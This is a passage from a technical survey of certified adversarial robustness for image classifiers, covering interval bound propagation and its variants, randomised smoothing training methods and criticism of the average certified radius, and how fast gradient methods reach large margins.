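They also tightened the bound by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction of scores. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 0 and 1, the correct class's score is h + 1, and a rival class's score is h. Separate intervals for the two scores, 1 to 2 and 0 to 1, prove only that the gap is at least 0. Subtracting the formulas first gives a gap of exactly 1.

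IBP bounds are very loose on ordinary networks, but training a network on these bounds makes them much tighter. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone certified Gowal and colleagues' network on 31.56% of the test images, and an exact solver with a time limit raised this only to 32.04%. At 2/255, the solver raised the figure more, from 44.12% to 50.02%.

**CROWN-IBP.** *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) combined the two approaches in CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and straight-line bounds only for the final scores. The straight-line bounds come from CROWN, which puts a line under each uncertain ReLU, with slope 0 if more of the input interval is negative and slope 1 if more is positive. During training, the loss shifts gradually from the CROWN-IBP bounds to pure IBP bounds. Both are true upper bounds, so any weighted average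 of them is too. In the original experiments, CROWN-IBP outperformed IBP on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and was more stable when ε rose quickly.

CROWN is not always tighter than IBP. In the worked example, it uses a flat line as the lower bound on the second ReLU. This gives f ≥ 0.5 − 0.5s, which has a minimum of −0.5, the same bound that IBP gives.

### Methods that give up the upper bound

IBP's errors accumulate from layer to layer, and training can reduce them only by restricting the network's weights, which lowers clean accuracy. Several later methods therefore train on a smaller estimate of the worst-case loss.

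- **SABR** first runs a PGD attack. It then applies IBP only to a small box of radius λε around the point that the attack found, moved if necessary so that it stays inside the full box. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it also shrinks the intervals after each ReLU.
- **TAPS** splits the network in two. It passes intervals through the first part and runs PGD on the second part, inside the box that the intervals define. The intervals overestimate the danger and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.
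- **MTL-IBP** adds the two losses with fixed weights: (1 − α) · (loss under PGD) + α · (loss on the IBP bounds).

None of these losses is a true upper bound. In the worked example, f is 1.5 wherever x₁ + x₂ is negative, so a PGD attack that starts there has no gradient to follow and doesn't move. The table gives each method's loss when its attack finds the worst point and when it gets stuck, with λ = 0.1 for SABR and α = 0.1 for MTL-IBP. TAPS splits the network after the first linear layer.

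| Training loss | Attack succeeds | Attack gets stuck | True upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 0.474 | 0.201 | No |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.826 | 0.826 | Yes |
| IBP | 0.974 | 0.974 | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.974 | 0.974 | Yes |
| SABR | 0.644 | 0.201 | No |
| TAPS | 0.974 | 0.201 | No |
| MTL-IBP | 0.524 | 0.279 | No |

The true worst loss is 0.474, so every figure in the "stuck" column for SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP is too low. TAPS does not improve on IBP here even when its attack succeeds, because interval propagation discards the dependence on the shared input before the attack begins.

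Underestimating the worst-case loss during training cannot produce a false certificate, because the loss only guides the choice of weights and a separate program certifies the finished network. Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB, a complete verifier, which settles every case given enough time. It computes bounds and, where these do not settle a case, splits the problem according to whether a particular ReLU is on or off.

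One split is enough in the worked example. Write s for x₁ + x₂. If s is at most 1, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 1, so f is at least 0.5. If s is at least 1, both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged and f is 1.5 − s + (s − 1) = 0.5. Together, the two cases prove that the network is robust on the whole box. Images that the verifier cannot decide within its time limit count as uncertified, so a poor training loss lowers the certified accuracy but does not make it incorrect.

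*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) tuned these methods over many settings and found that SABR is generally better when clean accuracy is the priority, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy is.

### Why tighter bounds often train worse

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds made worse training losses, even though a tighter bound certifies more images on a given network. They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five different bounds and certified it at ε = 0.3. To measure each bound's tightness, they plotted the share of images it certified on an ordinary network against the radius and took the area under the curve.

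| Bound | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox uses intervals only at uncertain ReLUs and tracks the other steps exactly. It is provably tighter than IBP, so any weights that IBP can certify, hBox can certify too. With a perfect optimiser, training on hBox could never give a lower certified accuracy. The fault must therefore lie in how gradient descent searches for the weights.

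One cause is that some bounds jump as the weights change. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a network outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is a weight between −1 and 1. The smallest output is always 1, and IBP computes it exactly. CROWN also gives 1 when w is zero or negative, because it bounds the ReLU from below with a flat line. When w is positive, CROWN uses a line of slope 1 instead, and the bound becomes w. The bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past zero, but the gradient just before the drop is zero, so gradient descent can't anticipate it. A large network has many ReLUs where this can happen.

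Sensitivity is another cause. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights by an amount δ and derived how each bound depends on δ. With IBP, the dependence is piecewise linear. With CROWN or Wong and Kolter's relaxation, it is a ratio of polynomials, because the slope u/(u − l) changes with δ and later layers combine many such slopes. The polynomials can have a degree of up to 2 · 3^B · M^(B+1), where M is the number of units per layer and B is the number of ReLU-and-linear blocks after the first. For B = 1 and M = 100, that is 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

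To test the effect of jumps, Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU, either by a fixed amount or by a smaller amount that jumped as the interval changed. The jumping version was always tighter. With a widening of up to 1, the fixed version reached a certified accuracy of 80.0%, while the jumping version reached 81.8% when the jumps were rare but only 57.0% when they were very frequent. So tightness helps, but frequent enough jumps outweigh its benefit. This is better evidence than the comparison of five bounds, which differ in several ways at once.

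The paradox has exceptions. The full CROWN-IBP method often beats IBP, and even the version without the shift did slightly better than IBP on one Fashion-MNIST network. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes smoothing the loss so that gradient descent can make use of tighter bounds. However, Mao and colleagues concluded that interval bounds were still the most effective for training.

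### What IBP training does to the weights

Intervals are accurate when the effects of an input on an output do not cancel. If two hidden units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output adds them, the output is 2x₁, so changing each input by up to ε moves it by at most 2ε. IBP gives each hidden unit a half-width of 2ε. It then gives the output a half-width of 4ε, because it does not account for x₂ cancelling out.

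Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define a network's tightness as the ratio of the true half-width to IBP's half-width. The tightness is ½ in this example. For two linear layers without a ReLU, they proved that the tightness is 1 exactly when all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, where a path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights.

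This is a severe restriction. If no weight is zero, then for any two inputs and two outputs, the signs of three of the four effects determine the sign of the fourth. For example, if the score for "cat" rises with each of two pixels and the score for "dog" rises with the first pixel, then the score for "dog" must also rise with the second. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely.

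Random starting weights are far from meeting this condition. Tightness at the start is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the layer width, about 0.056 for 500 units, and falls exponentially with depth. Mao, Müller and colleagues used a local version of the ratio to measure tightness in ReLU networks after training. The table shows results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak interval penalty, and its accuracies come from its original publication.

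| Training | Radius | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

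Clean accuracy falls steadily as tightness rises. At a radius of 2/255, IBP makes the network much tighter than it needs to be, since a complete verifier can certify more images on a network with a tightness of only 0.033. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy. This explains why SABR helps most at small radii. Its tightness depends mainly on the size of the small box it passes through the network, so a smaller box restricts the weights less.

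The same analysis favours wide networks over deep ones. When Mao, Müller and colleagues varied the depth of IBP-trained networks from 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network raised IBP-R's certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 2/255 from 60.87% to 62.03%.

### What intervals cannot certify

Training cannot remove some of IBP's limits. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, considered three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one in a different class from the outer two. The largest input margin a classifier can give all three is 1, and the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, achieves it. But for inputs within a radius r of 0, IBP computes the lower bound as if both ReLUs could equal r at once.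 The bound is therefore 1 − 2r, so IBP can certify the middle point only for radii below ½.

Other networks let IBP certify a larger radius, but Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network lets it certify every radius below 1 at all three points. The output of such a network would have to be zero at both −1 and 1, where the classes meet. They showed that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, IBP's output range for some interval strictly between them includes that value. So at some radius below 1, IBP could not rule out an output of zero.

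This theorem limits IBP only at radii very close to 1. In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev had already proved that some networks approximate any continuous function as closely as desired and have almost exact IBP bounds. So for any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, there is a network for which IBP can certify all three points. The theorem can therefore hardly explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is so far below clean accuracy, although Mirman and colleagues suggest that it is part of the explanation.

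The result for networks with one hidden layer is stronger. If points spaced 2 apart alternate between two classes, IBP cannot certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of them at radius α for any such network. For a radius of 0.1, that means 25 or more points. A network with one hidden layer that is robust at all these points always exists, so the limit comes from IBP rather than the classification task. Deeper networks can overcome this limit, but the existence theorem does not give the required network size or guarantee that gradient descent would find such a network.

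### Distillation from an adversarially trained teacher

Recent work keeps the interval term and improves the attack term. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a teacher network on PGD attacks and then freeze it. A student with the same architecture learns from the loss

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x_adv) + α · (loss on the student's IBP bounds)

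KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. Training pushes the student's probabilities for an attacked image x_adv toward the teacher's probabilities for the unaltered image x. PGD computes x_adv by attacking the student. The method, AD-CERT, is MTL-IBP with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label, which requires one additional run of the teacher per image.

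Melis and colleagues proved that the gradient of the first term with respect to each of the student's scores is the student's probability for that class minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the gradients for these two scores are zero when the student gives the same probabilities, which puts the scores log 8, or about 2.08, apart. With ordinary labels the target probability is 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP, though they did not test this explanation separately. Unlike an ordinary attack loss, the first term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the whole loss is not an upper bound. A complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, provides the certificates.

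The closest competitor is CC-DIST, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). CC-DIST trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, with published figures for the other methods. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data and radius | MTL-IBP | CC-DIST | AD-CERT |
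|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% / 64.41% | 81.55% / 64.60% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% / 35.41% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% / 27.73% | 43.78% / 27.88% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in each row, but it leads CC-DIST by less than half a point, and CC-DIST's clean accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points higher. Part of AD-CERT's lead over MTL-IBP may come from the verifier, since Mao and colleagues certified the MTL-IBP networks with MN-BaB. SortNet, a network with a special architecture and a Lipschitz constant of 1, still leads at 8/255 with a certified accuracy of 40.39%.

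Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-DIST with their own teacher and settings, and AD-CERT then led by 5.40 points at 2/255. But the retrained CC-DIST reached only 59.80%, almost five points below its published result. They acknowledge that more tuning might close much of this gap. In the same comparison, AD-CERT scored 35.60% at 8/255 instead of 35.84%, a difference nearly as large as its lead over the published CC-DIST.

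In the experiments without the interval term, students trained to match the teacher on attacked images kept most of its robustness, with 41.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 compared with the teacher's 42.48%. Students that matched it only on unaltered images were slightly more accurate than the teacher on clean images, but their accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.52%. Adding the interval term made the networks certifiable but reduced their clean accuracy. The AD-CERT student's clean accuracy was 9.5 points below its teacher's at 2/255 and almost 20 points below at 8/255.

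## Training smoothed classifiers for larger certified radii

Interval bounds loosen as networks get deeper, and deterministic Lipschitz certificates need specially built layers. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems by certifying a smoothed classifier, which returns the class the network predicts most often across many noisy copies of the input. It works with any network, including large ones for ImageNet, but the certificate holds only with a chosen probability, and computing it takes about 100,000 runs of the network per image.

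### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Gaussian noise adds to each pixel value an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier answers with the class that the underlying network, called the base network, gives most often under this noise. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first robustness guarantee for such classifiers, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest ℓ2 radius that the two probabilities allow:

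certified radius = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is (0.5/2) × (1.28 − (−1.28)) = 0.64.

The proof is based on the base network most vulnerable to attack. An attacker who changes the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Suppose there are two classes and the network classifies 90% of the cloud correctly. The network that loses the most accuracy has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. After a shift of length r, it is right on a share Φ(1.28 − r/0.5) of the copies, which is 75% at r = 0.3 and 50% at r = 0.64. Every other base network with the same p_A does at least as well, so the vote cannot change before r = 0.64. Because this worst-case network could exist, nobody can prove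 a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

Smoothing is itself a Lipschitz constraint, imposed by the noise instead of the weights. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved that Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, whatever the base network. If these values are used as scores, the output margin in the example is 2.56. At σ = 0.5, an attacker can lower one score and raise the other by at most 2 each per unit of distance, so the margin stays positive up to a distance of at least 2.56/4 = 0.64.

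### Certification by sampling

There is no practical formula for p_A for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They run the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then on 100,000 new copies to count how often that class wins. From the count they compute a lower limit on p_A that is correct with at least 99.9% probability, and they use one minus this limit as the upper limit on p_B. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(lower limit). If the lower limit is ½ or less, the procedure abstains.

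The number of samples caps the radius. Even if all n samples get the same answer, the lower limit is only 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 samples this is 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.8σ. For 1,000 samples the cap is about 2.5σ. At σ = 0.25, no network, however robust, can get a certified radius of 1 from 100,000 samples.

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. It proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares, then calibrating once to turn its predictions into radii that hold with high probability. Without a certificate, an ImageNet prediction from 100 noisy copies took only 0.15 seconds, although the classifier then abstained on 12% of images.

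Replacing p_B by 1 − p_A simplifies the formula but can reduce the certified radius. If p_A is 0.45, p_B is 0.2 and σ is 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18, while the simplified one certifies no radius. The full formula requires bounding the probabilities of all the classes at once. With 1,000 classes, the usual correction allows each bound only a thousandth of the permitted error, which makes the bounds looser. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon et al., 2025) reduces this effect by grouping the rarely chosen classes and bounding each group as a whole.

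### Training on noise and on attacks

The formula holds for any base network, but a network trained without noise does badly on noisy images, so its certified radii are small or zero. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28, far more than any radius that smoothing can certify at that noise level. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base network on noisy copies of the training images, with the correct labels. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still lists the need for such training as one of the method's two key limitations, along with the computation needed for sampling.

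A larger σ allows larger certified radii but lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and clean accuracy was 67%. To certify 12% at a radius of 3, they needed σ = 1, and clean accuracy fell to 44%.

SmoothAdv, the method of Salman and colleagues, adds adversarial training, with an attack aimed at the smoothed classifier. The attack looks for the point x′ within the radius that maximises

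−log(average over the noise δ of F_y(x′ + δ))

where F_y is the probability that the base network gives the correct class. The order of the logarithm and the average matters. Suppose the network gives the correct class 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. Pushing the 0.001 down to 0.00001 barely changes the logarithm of the average, just as it barely changes the vote. It would raise the average of the two separate losses by 2.3, so an attack on that average wastes its effort on copies it has already won. Earlier attacks of that kind had been ineffective. Training then uses noisy copies of the point that the attack finds. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 43% with noise-only training to 58%. On ImageNet it rose from 49% to 56%.

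These ℓ2 certificates also cover some ℓ∞ changes. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.435, and at that radius the best network of Salman and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 68.2% and a clean accuracy of 86.2%. Both figures are higher than the 65.08% and 79.21% that Melis and colleagues reached in 2026 with bound-based training, although the smoothing certificate is only probabilistic and some of the candidate networks were trained on extra images. For an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, the equivalent ℓ2 radius is 1.74, where the smoothed networks reached a certified accuracy of only about 25%, compared with almost 36% for bound-based training.

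### A hinge on the certified radius

SmoothAdv raises the radius indirectly. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, put the radius into the loss, which also removes the need for an attack and so shortens training. The loss for one image is

−log ẑ_y + (λσ/2) · max(0, γ − ξ), where ξ = Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y) − Φ⁻¹(ẑ_r)

Here ẑ_y is the average probability of the correct class over a few noisy copies of the image (16 on CIFAR-10), and ẑ_r is the highest average among the wrong classes. The hinge term applies only to images for which ẑ_y exceeds ẑ_r, and λ sets its weight. The radius is σξ/2, so the hinge reaches zero at a radius of σγ/2. Zhai and colleagues set γ to 8, which makes the target radius 4σ, just above 3.8σ, the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify.

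The averages are a soft substitute for the vote. If the network classifies 14 of 16 noisy copies correctly, a tiny change to the weights leaves the count at 14, so the count's gradient is zero. The average probability does change, so gradient descent can use it. Multiplying the scores by 16 before computing the probabilities pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which brings their average close to the vote share. Zhai and colleagues proved that the radius formula also holds for the soft classifier, but they measured their results with the usual vote.

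The hinge also limits the gradients. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is 5.7 at a probability of 0.9 and about 300 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, but the term stops contributing once ξ reaches γ.

To compare methods, Zhai and colleagues reported the average certified radius, which is the mean over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. By this measure MACER beat SmoothAdv at every noise level on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, traced the CIFAR-10 figures to a sample of 500 consecutive test images. On the full test set of 10,000, the released MACER networks fell behind the best-tuned SmoothAdv ones:

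| Average certified radius, CIFAR-10 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.424 | 0.525 | 0.542 |
| SmoothAdv, best settings | 0.544 | 0.717 | 0.785 |
| MACER, 500 images | 0.556 | 0.726 | 0.792 |
| MACER, full test set | 0.531 | 0.691 | 0.744 |
| Noise and consistency (λ = 20) | 0.551 | 0.737 | 0.742 |

MACER remains far ahead of noise-only training, so rewarding the radius does enlarge it.

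### Rewarding agreement instead of confidence

Jeong and Shin proposed the method in the last row of the table. They objected that the soft average is stricter than the certificate requires. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and the other class 0.4 on every noisy copy, it classifies every copy correctly, so the true p_A is 1. The soft formula at σ = 0.5 still gives a radius of only 0.13.

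Their loss asks for the same answer on every copy, without asking for high confidence:

average over δ of [ CE(F(x + δ), y) + λ · CE(F(x + δ), F̂(x)) ]

CE is cross-entropy, F(x + δ) is the list of class probabilities for one noisy copy, and F̂(x) is the average of those lists over the noisy copies. The first term is the loss used in noise-only training. The second penalises differences between the network's prediction on each noisy copy and its average prediction. Two noisy copies per image were usually enough.

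At σ = 0.5, this addition did better than the best SmoothAdv network, but clean accuracy dropped from 65.7% to 59.0%. With λ = 10, accuracy dropped only to 64.8%, and the average radius was still 0.725. At σ = 1, SmoothAdv still did better, and combining the two methods raised SmoothAdv's average radius from 0.785 to 0.799. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, combined MACER with SmoothAdv by applying MACER's hinge at the adversarial points that SmoothAdv finds.

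### What is wrong with the average radius

All these comparisons rely on the average certified radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025; first posted in October 2024) argues that researchers should stop using it. Of the 13 conference papers on smoothing that it surveys from 2020 to 2024, seven claimed the best results based on this average alone.

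One objection to average certified radius is that a classifier that always gives the same answer can score arbitrarily high, given enough samples per image. Sun and colleagues compare such a classifier with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, using two equally common classes and σ = 1. With 100 samples per image, the more accurate classifier scores higher, at 0.756 to 0.750. With 200, the constant classifier leads by 0.913 to 0.909, and it stays ahead as the number of samples grows, although it is wrong on half the images.

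The average also rewards improvement unevenly. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.49 on a hard image adds nothing. MACER's loss is uneven in a similar way. With two classes and its settings for σ = 0.5, moving the correct class's average probability from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers the loss by 0.13, while moving it from 0.40 to 0.41 lowers it by only 0.025.

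Sun and colleagues found this effect in trained networks by comparing the gradients from easy images (p_A above ½) and hard ones. With noise-only training, the average gradient of the easy images was 0.45 times that of the hard ones. The ratio was 0.78 for consistency regularisation, 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS, a 2023 method that had the highest average radius until then. Every other method they tested had lower clean accuracy than noise-only training and overtook it in certified accuracy only at larger radii. At σ = 0.25, this is partly because their noise-only baseline was stronger. They trained it on four noisy copies per image and it reached 81.3% clean accuracy, while the noise-only network that Jeong and Shin tested reached 76.6%, below MACER's 79.5%.

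They then tried to raise the average on purpose by neglecting hard images. Starting from noise-only training on CIFAR-10, they made three changes partway through:

- They permanently discarded every training image with p_A below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ. This removed 9% of the images at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.
- They showed the network the remaining images more often the larger their estimated radius was.
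- They replaced random noise that the network handled correctly with noise of the same length that fooled it, where they could find some.

The resulting averages were 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844, against 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. The leads at the two lower noise levels are tiny, and over three repeated runs the average at σ = 0.25 was 0.561, which is no record. The lead at σ = 1 is clear. On ImageNet the recipe set no records but recovered 85% to 97% of the gain that the best earlier methods had made over noise-only training. The certified accuracies at σ = 1 on CIFAR-10 show where the gain came from:

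| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| MACER | 0.760 | 39.5% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 18.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 43.7% | 36.9% | 30.5% | 18.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

The gains at large radii are real, as Sun and colleagues say. Someone who needs protection at a radius of 2 is better served by any of the last three networks than by the first. The average doesn't show that the network with the record classifies almost ten percentage points fewer images correctly.

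### Measures and methods since the criticism

Sun and colleagues propose reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated from many samples, instead of the average. One network is better than another only if, for every p from ½ to 1, it has a larger share of images with p_A of at least p. Many pairs of networks have no clear winner by this standard. The distribution also gives the certified accuracy for any number of samples without running the network again. For example, at σ = 1, certifying a radius of 0.5 from 100 samples with 99% confidence requires a p_A of about 0.81. Their network reaches that on 31.6% of images, compared with the 36.5% it certifies with 100,000 samples. When the number of samples is fixed, they recommend comparing the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels.

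*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still uses the average radius to estimate how much drawing fewer samples weakens certification.

Sun and colleagues also want the noise level to vary between inputs, which would ease the trade-off that a single σ imposes. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does this with a second network that picks σ for each image. The method estimates each training image's radius at several noise levels, using only 100 noisy copies, and the second network is trained to favour the best level. This network needs its own certified radius, because an attacker who could change its choice of σ would undermine the certificate. The method uses consistency regularisation to enlarge that radius.

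## How quickly gradient methods reach a large margin

Lipschitz layers, computed bounds and smoothing affect how large a margin a network can reach. This section covers how many training steps it takes to get there, and most of the theory is about linear classifiers. If a linear classifier has no constant term, its normalised margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example, so robustness on the training data grows faster when the margin does. The results below for linear classifiers assume separable data, meaning that some straight boundary classifies every training example correctly.

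### Why gradient descent slows down

For a single weight w, a single example with output margin w, and the exponential loss e^(−w), the gradient is as large as the loss, so a step of gradient descent with step size η raises w by ηe^(−w). This makes e^w grow by roughly η per step, so starting from w = 0, w is about ln(1 + ηt) after t steps. With η = 1, w is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million, so taking a thousand times as many steps only doubles the margin.

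Larger weights don't improve the margin unless their direction improves too. Wang, Min and Wu (2023), in *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling*, use three points to show how the size and direction of the weights are connected. In one version of their example, the inputs (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have label +1 and the input (−0.6, −0.8) has label −1. The last point is the negative of the first and has the opposite label, so for a boundary through the origin it acts as a second copy of the first. The weight vector with the largest margin points along (1, 0), and its margin is 0.6.

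With weights (w₁, w₂), the output margin is 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ for two of the points and 0.6w₁ − 0.8w₂ for the third. The first two therefore pull w₂ up and the third pulls it down, and these pulls balance when 2e^(−0.8w₂) = e^(0.8w₂), which gives w₂ ≈ 0.43. After that w₂ hardly moves, and the weight vector turns towards (1, 0) only because w₁ keeps growing. Since w₁ grows like log t, the angle between the weight vector and (1, 0) shrinks like 1/log t.

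With a step size of 1, w₁ is about 9.7 after a thousand steps and 21.2 after a million. The margin is 0.564 after a thousand steps and 0.584 after a million. Reaching 0.594, which is 99% of the maximum, would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps.

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the angle between gradient descent's direction and the best direction shrinks at least as fast as 1/log t. Wang, Min and Wu proved that, under mild conditions on the data, it shrinks no faster. The main exception is data on which the pulls of the support vectors already balance along the best direction. For instance, if the third point is removed from the example, gradient descent started at zero finds exactly the best direction in one step.

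The margin can converge somewhat faster than the angle. In the three-point example, tilting the boundary brings it closer to at least one point, so the margin lost is proportional to the angle. With only one support vector, it is proportional to the square of the angle. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) gives such a case, with the single input (1, 0) and starting weights (0, c). Gradient descent never changes the second weight, so the margin after t steps is about 1 − c²/(2 ln² t). The paper's lower bound of e^(c/(1−α)) steps to reach a margin of α is too high. For c = 1 and α = 0.5 it gives more than seven steps, but two are enough. The correct figure for α close to 1 is about e^(c/√(2(1−α))), which is still exponential.

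### Methods that avoid the slowdown

**Normalised gradient descent** divides each gradient by the current loss, so the steps no longer shrink as the loss falls. In the three-point example, every step adds exactly 0.6 to w₁. Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky (2021), in *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration*, list proved rates at which the gap to the maximum margin shrinks. The rate is 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors, if the step size also falls like 1/√t, and 1/t if the step size stays at 1. Lyu and Li used the same idea when they raised the step size as the loss of their MNIST networks fell.

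**Dual acceleration** adds momentum. The normalised gradient step is a weighted average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, and an example's weight is proportional to e^(−output margin). Of all possible weighted averages, the shortest one points in the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, and its length is the maximum margin. In the three-point example it is (0.6, 0). Normalised gradient descent is in effect a search for this shortest average, which optimisers call the dual problem. Ji and colleagues accelerated the search with Nesterov's momentum method and translated the result back into an update of the weights:

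g ← (t/(t + 1)) · (g + ∇L/L)

w ← w − (g + ∇L/L), using the new g

The vector g accumulates past gradients and grows in proportion to t, so w₁ grows like t². For n examples of length at most 1 and a maximum margin of γ, the margin after t steps is at least

γ − 4(1 + ln n)(1 + 2 ln(t + 1)) / (γ(t + 1)²)

With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1, this guarantees more than 95% of the maximum margin after 1,000 steps, but nothing after 100. The length of g also gives upper and lower bounds on γ², and the gap between them shrinks like 1/t² even if the data are not separable. The method can therefore prove that no linear classifier has a margin above a certain size.

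**Progressive rescaling gradient descent (PRGD)**, the method of Wang, Min and Wu, uses the fact that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the margin unchanged. In the three-point example, normalised gradient descent gets stuck at w₂ ≈ 0.43 because the pulls balance there. Multiplying both weights by the factor that makes w₂ equal to 1 keeps their direction but unbalances the pulls on w₂, and the next normalised step lowers w₂ to 0.66. Each round of rescaling and stepping reduces the ratio of w₂ to w₁ by at least a third, so the error shrinks exponentially.

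This version of the example chooses the factor using knowledge of the best direction. In practice, someone using PRGD has to fix a schedule of growing weight sizes in advance, and the theorem guarantees only that a suitable schedule exists.

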